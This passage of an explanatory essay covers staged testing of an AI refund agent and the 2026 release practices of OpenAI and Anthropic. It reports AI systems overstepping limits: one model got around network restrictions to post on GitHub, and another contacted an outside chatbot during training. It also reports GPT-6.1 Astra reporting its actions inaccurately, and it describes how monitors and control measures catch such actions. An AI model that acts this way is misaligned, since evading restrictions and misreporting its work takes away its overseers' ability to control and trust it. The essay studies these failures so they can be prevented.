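Before the agent passes the shadow test, the shop wants to rule out a serious error rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, this requires 3/0.001, or 3,000, cases with no serious errors. The shop receives about 333 requests a day, so it could collect enough in nine days, but nine days in March would include no Christmas returns and perhaps no sale. Taking 100 random requests a day for 30 days gives the same number of cases with more variety. If a grader needs four minutes for each case, grading takes 200 hours.

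An agent with a 92% success rate can pass only if nearly all its failures are minor, such as needless escalations. Even a much safer agent can fail by bad luck. The shop can reduce this risk by allowing one error in a longer test:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of no error in 3,000 cases | Chance of at most one error in 4,750 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
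| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 90% | 99% |

An agent whose error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 is equally likely to pass either test. Good agents pass the longer test more often, but it takes more than one and a half times as long. The difference matters more when several stages each have such a test. An agent that makes one serious error in 10,000 cases has only about a 40% chance of getting through the shadow test, live use with approval and the small release without an error.

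The shop has to choose between these tests before it sees any results. After one error in 3,000 cases, the developers will be tempted to call it minor or switch to the longer test. Someone outside their team should decide how serious each error is.

Repeated attempts also make the test easier to pass by chance. If an agent's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the shop tests it up to three times without improving it, its chance of passing at least once rises from 5% to 14%. The shop should record every attempt, and start again with new cases after a real repair.

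An agent that passes could still make up to 10 serious errors in a month when it handles 10,000 refunds. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do and how often staff make the same ones.

### Turning failures into training data

Failures are valuable training material, but training on a test case would spoil the test. Suppose the agent fails a case involving an expired gift card in the replay test, and the testers find 19 more customers with the same problem in the shop's records. They give ten of the 20 cases to the developers for training and keep the other ten for testing.

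The developers use their ten cases to find the cause of the failure. Perhaps the refund tool rejects expired cards and the agent keeps trying instead of calling for help. A language model then writes 200 new cases with the same cause but different customers, products, dates and wording. The developers add these to the training data but leave out the real conversations. If the retrained agent solves all ten of the developers' cases but only five of the testers', it has learned the details of some examples but not the general rule.

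Once the developers have seen the testers' ten cases, those cases can still show whether an old fault has returned, but testing the next repair requires new ones. The 200 invented cases would make up nearly 4% of the training data, although such customers make up only 0.1% of real customers. This overrepresentation is fine in training, but a test with the same imbalance would have to correct for it when estimating the failure rate.

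Real test cases can reach training in less obvious ways. A developer might paste one into the agent's instructions as an example. Someone might give real conversations as samples to the model that generates invented customers, or the company that supplies the agent's model might train on the messages the shop sends it. Even if nobody copies a case, developers who revise the instructions 50 times against the same 1,000 conversations will fit the instructions to those conversations.

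Testers should store the test cases where developers can't open them, and report only the total score until the stage ends. They should also split the records between training and test by customer. Otherwise a customer's message about a cracked kettle could go into training and their follow-up into the test.

### Retesting after a change

A change to the agent can affect cases that have nothing to do with its purpose:

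| Change | What it could break | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new underlying model | Anything | Every stage, with new cases for the shadow test |
| New instructions | Cases that the change wasn't meant to affect | Synthetic tasks, faults and replay, then a short period with approval |
| A new or altered tool | The choice between tools, and recovery from errors | Faults involving that tool, then approval for every action that uses it |
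| A new refund policy | The expected answers in old test cases | The same as for new instructions, after staff have corrected the answers |

Repeating the full 3,000-case test after every small change, such as a new greeting, would stall improvements, so a shop has to judge which changes could affect payments. It can check that judgement by running the old and new versions on the same 1,000 replayed cases and reading each case where their decisions differ. This check takes little work, but it can easily miss a rare new error.

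OpenAI has comparable rules for its own models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's abilities or a new integration raises the risk. At least every six months, it also considers whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. OpenAI's published framework lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments.

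### OpenAI's stages in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's path into research, staff use and release. A model moves on only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company relies on different protections at each stage:

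| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in a sealed environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees' real work, outside the sealed environment | The model's own alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | Individuals and organisations | The model's own alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

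Moving to staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages and source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around safety limits and how easily monitors can follow its actions, and it replays past coding sessions. Before release, it adds automated attacks, reviews the alerts from staff use and has outsiders test the most capable models. An internal advisory group can examine the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

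This resembles live use with approval, and OpenAI's employees are the first customers. Employees can report problems quickly and have agreed to the company's rules, but they aren't a random sample of users. The refund shop could also let its own staff claim refunds first, as long as it didn't treat their requests as representative of customers' requests.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one problem that came to light when a small number of employees used a model built to run for very long periods. The model was supposed to post a result only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for it on the public site GitHub. The model got around its network restrictions and posted it there. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such behaviour, partly because earlier models tended to give up when they met an obstacle.

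OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that examines the whole trajectory instead of one action at a time. The researchers then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged that the ones they missed were of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

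This is good evidence for limiting access at first, though it comes from the company itself and includes no failure rates. The replay covered known situations, so the weeks of renewed use are the better test of the repair. Although OpenAI soon closed the GitHub post, other people had already copied the method, which rollback could not undo.

For a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could block even staff from using the model. OpenAI first released it to a limited set of organisations in a security programme, with paying customers and developers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Rare faults usually take longer than a few days to find, though that can be enough time to find common ones.

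### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised task and reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

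*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. The lesson for the shop is that a higher average shouldn't make up for a failed safety gate. If a new version of the refund agent handles 96% of cases correctly instead of 92%, but more often tells customers it has made refunds when it hasn't, the shop should keep the old version.

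The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned release because of its own tests, but not how reliable those tests are. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomes the decision but argues that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also warns that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem, so developers need evidence beyond those tests. The ten gift-card cases that the shop's testers kept back are a small example of such evidence.

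### An outside check

Developers can misjudge their own evidence even when they follow their own rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains why the company thinks the risk from its models is low and describes its review of models before staff use them. In October, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of the report's section on misalignment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the same evidence may not be enough for a more capable model, even if its test results look just as good.

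METR's review is limited as an outside check. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and calls its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. The review also appeared about two months after the report, so it examined Anthropic's reasoning but wasn't a condition of release.

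METR's second review covered the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on AI that speeds up AI research, and METR had much more access to private data for it. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The reviews cover different questions, so the extra access may not explain the disagreement. OpenAI has started a trial in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work as assessors on its premises (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

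A refund shop could ask an accountant or another department, rather than a research institute, to draw a random sample from the raw logs, grade it, and report directly to whoever decides on the release. A reviewer who sees only a summary can find errors in the developers' reasoning, but can't see the conversations the developers left out.

### The cost of waiting

Staged testing delays the full release of a useful product. In the illustrative plan, the stages take almost four months: 30 days for the shadow test, 30 days for live use with approval at 100 requests a day, and seven weeks for the small release. However, the agent already serves customers in the second month, and laboratory tests for the next version can run during these stages.

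Suppose the agent saves the shop $2 on each request, or $20,000 a month after full release, and a serious error costs $200 on average. An agent that makes a serious error on one request in 100 would wipe out the whole saving. At one in 1,000, errors would cost $2,000 a month, so another month of testing to prove an even lower rate wouldn't pay for itself. The objection is therefore right about small, reversible errors, but it is much weaker for harm that money can't repair, such as revealing a customer's address to a violent former partner.

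Competition makes it harder to delay a release for more testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work in August, days after Anthropic had said its safeguards were strong enough for it to carry on at the same pace. Axios notes that this could put the companies on different release schedules. If customers move to the company that tests less, the other company's caution protects fewer people.

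Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, replies in the Science Media Centre's collection that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car whose brakes sometimes fail. This is a strong argument for holding back a model with a known defect, as OpenAI did, but it helps less in deciding how long to search for unknown defects. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield calls instead for clear rules led by governments. A rule that applied to every company would also reduce the disadvantage of waiting.

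### Approvers who stop paying attention

An employee who has approved 500 correct refunds in a row may approve the next one without reading it. If that refund is wrong, the approval won't catch the error, and the test results will be misleading because the error will count as a success.

The shop can measure what share of wrong refunds its staff catch by planting errors. Suppose it mixes 50 wrong refunds into the 3,000 real proposals and blocks their payment whatever the approver decides. If staff catch 40, they catch about 80%, although with only 50 planted errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 90%. At 80%, a month with no errors detected among the real proposals rules out only an error rate above 1 in 800. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the shop would need 3,750 cases or a second reader. The planted errors should resemble the agent's own, because staff will notice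 a $4,000 refund for a kettle more easily than a payment to a customer who never fully agreed to it.

People can also respond too slowly even when they are paying attention. On September 20, an agent in training at OpenAI found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

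The shop can divide the work the same way. The payment system should automatically block a second refund for the same kettle, so that staff decide only what software can't, such as whether "fine, whatever" means the customer agrees. Approvers should see the order and the customer's exact words beside the proposed refund, and should have few enough cases that they can read each one.

### What only full release can reveal

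Some problems appear only at full scale. Customers may share a phrase that persuades the agent to pay, or thousands may write at once after a product recall. Baronchelli points out that testing one AI agent alone can't always predict how a group will behave, because the size of the group can change the outcome. If suppliers and customers start using agents too, the refund agent will face situations that no earlier stage included.

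The shop should still release the agent gradually, because a fault that takes a week to notice can affect about 2,300 requests at full release but only about 120 when the agent handles 5% of them. A small release also lets the shop practise its rollback before it has to rely on one. But results from a partial release are never a completely safe guide to full release, so the shop should treat full release as one more test. It can keep the limit for each item, have staff read 100 random conversations a week, and require approval again as soon as a serious error appears.
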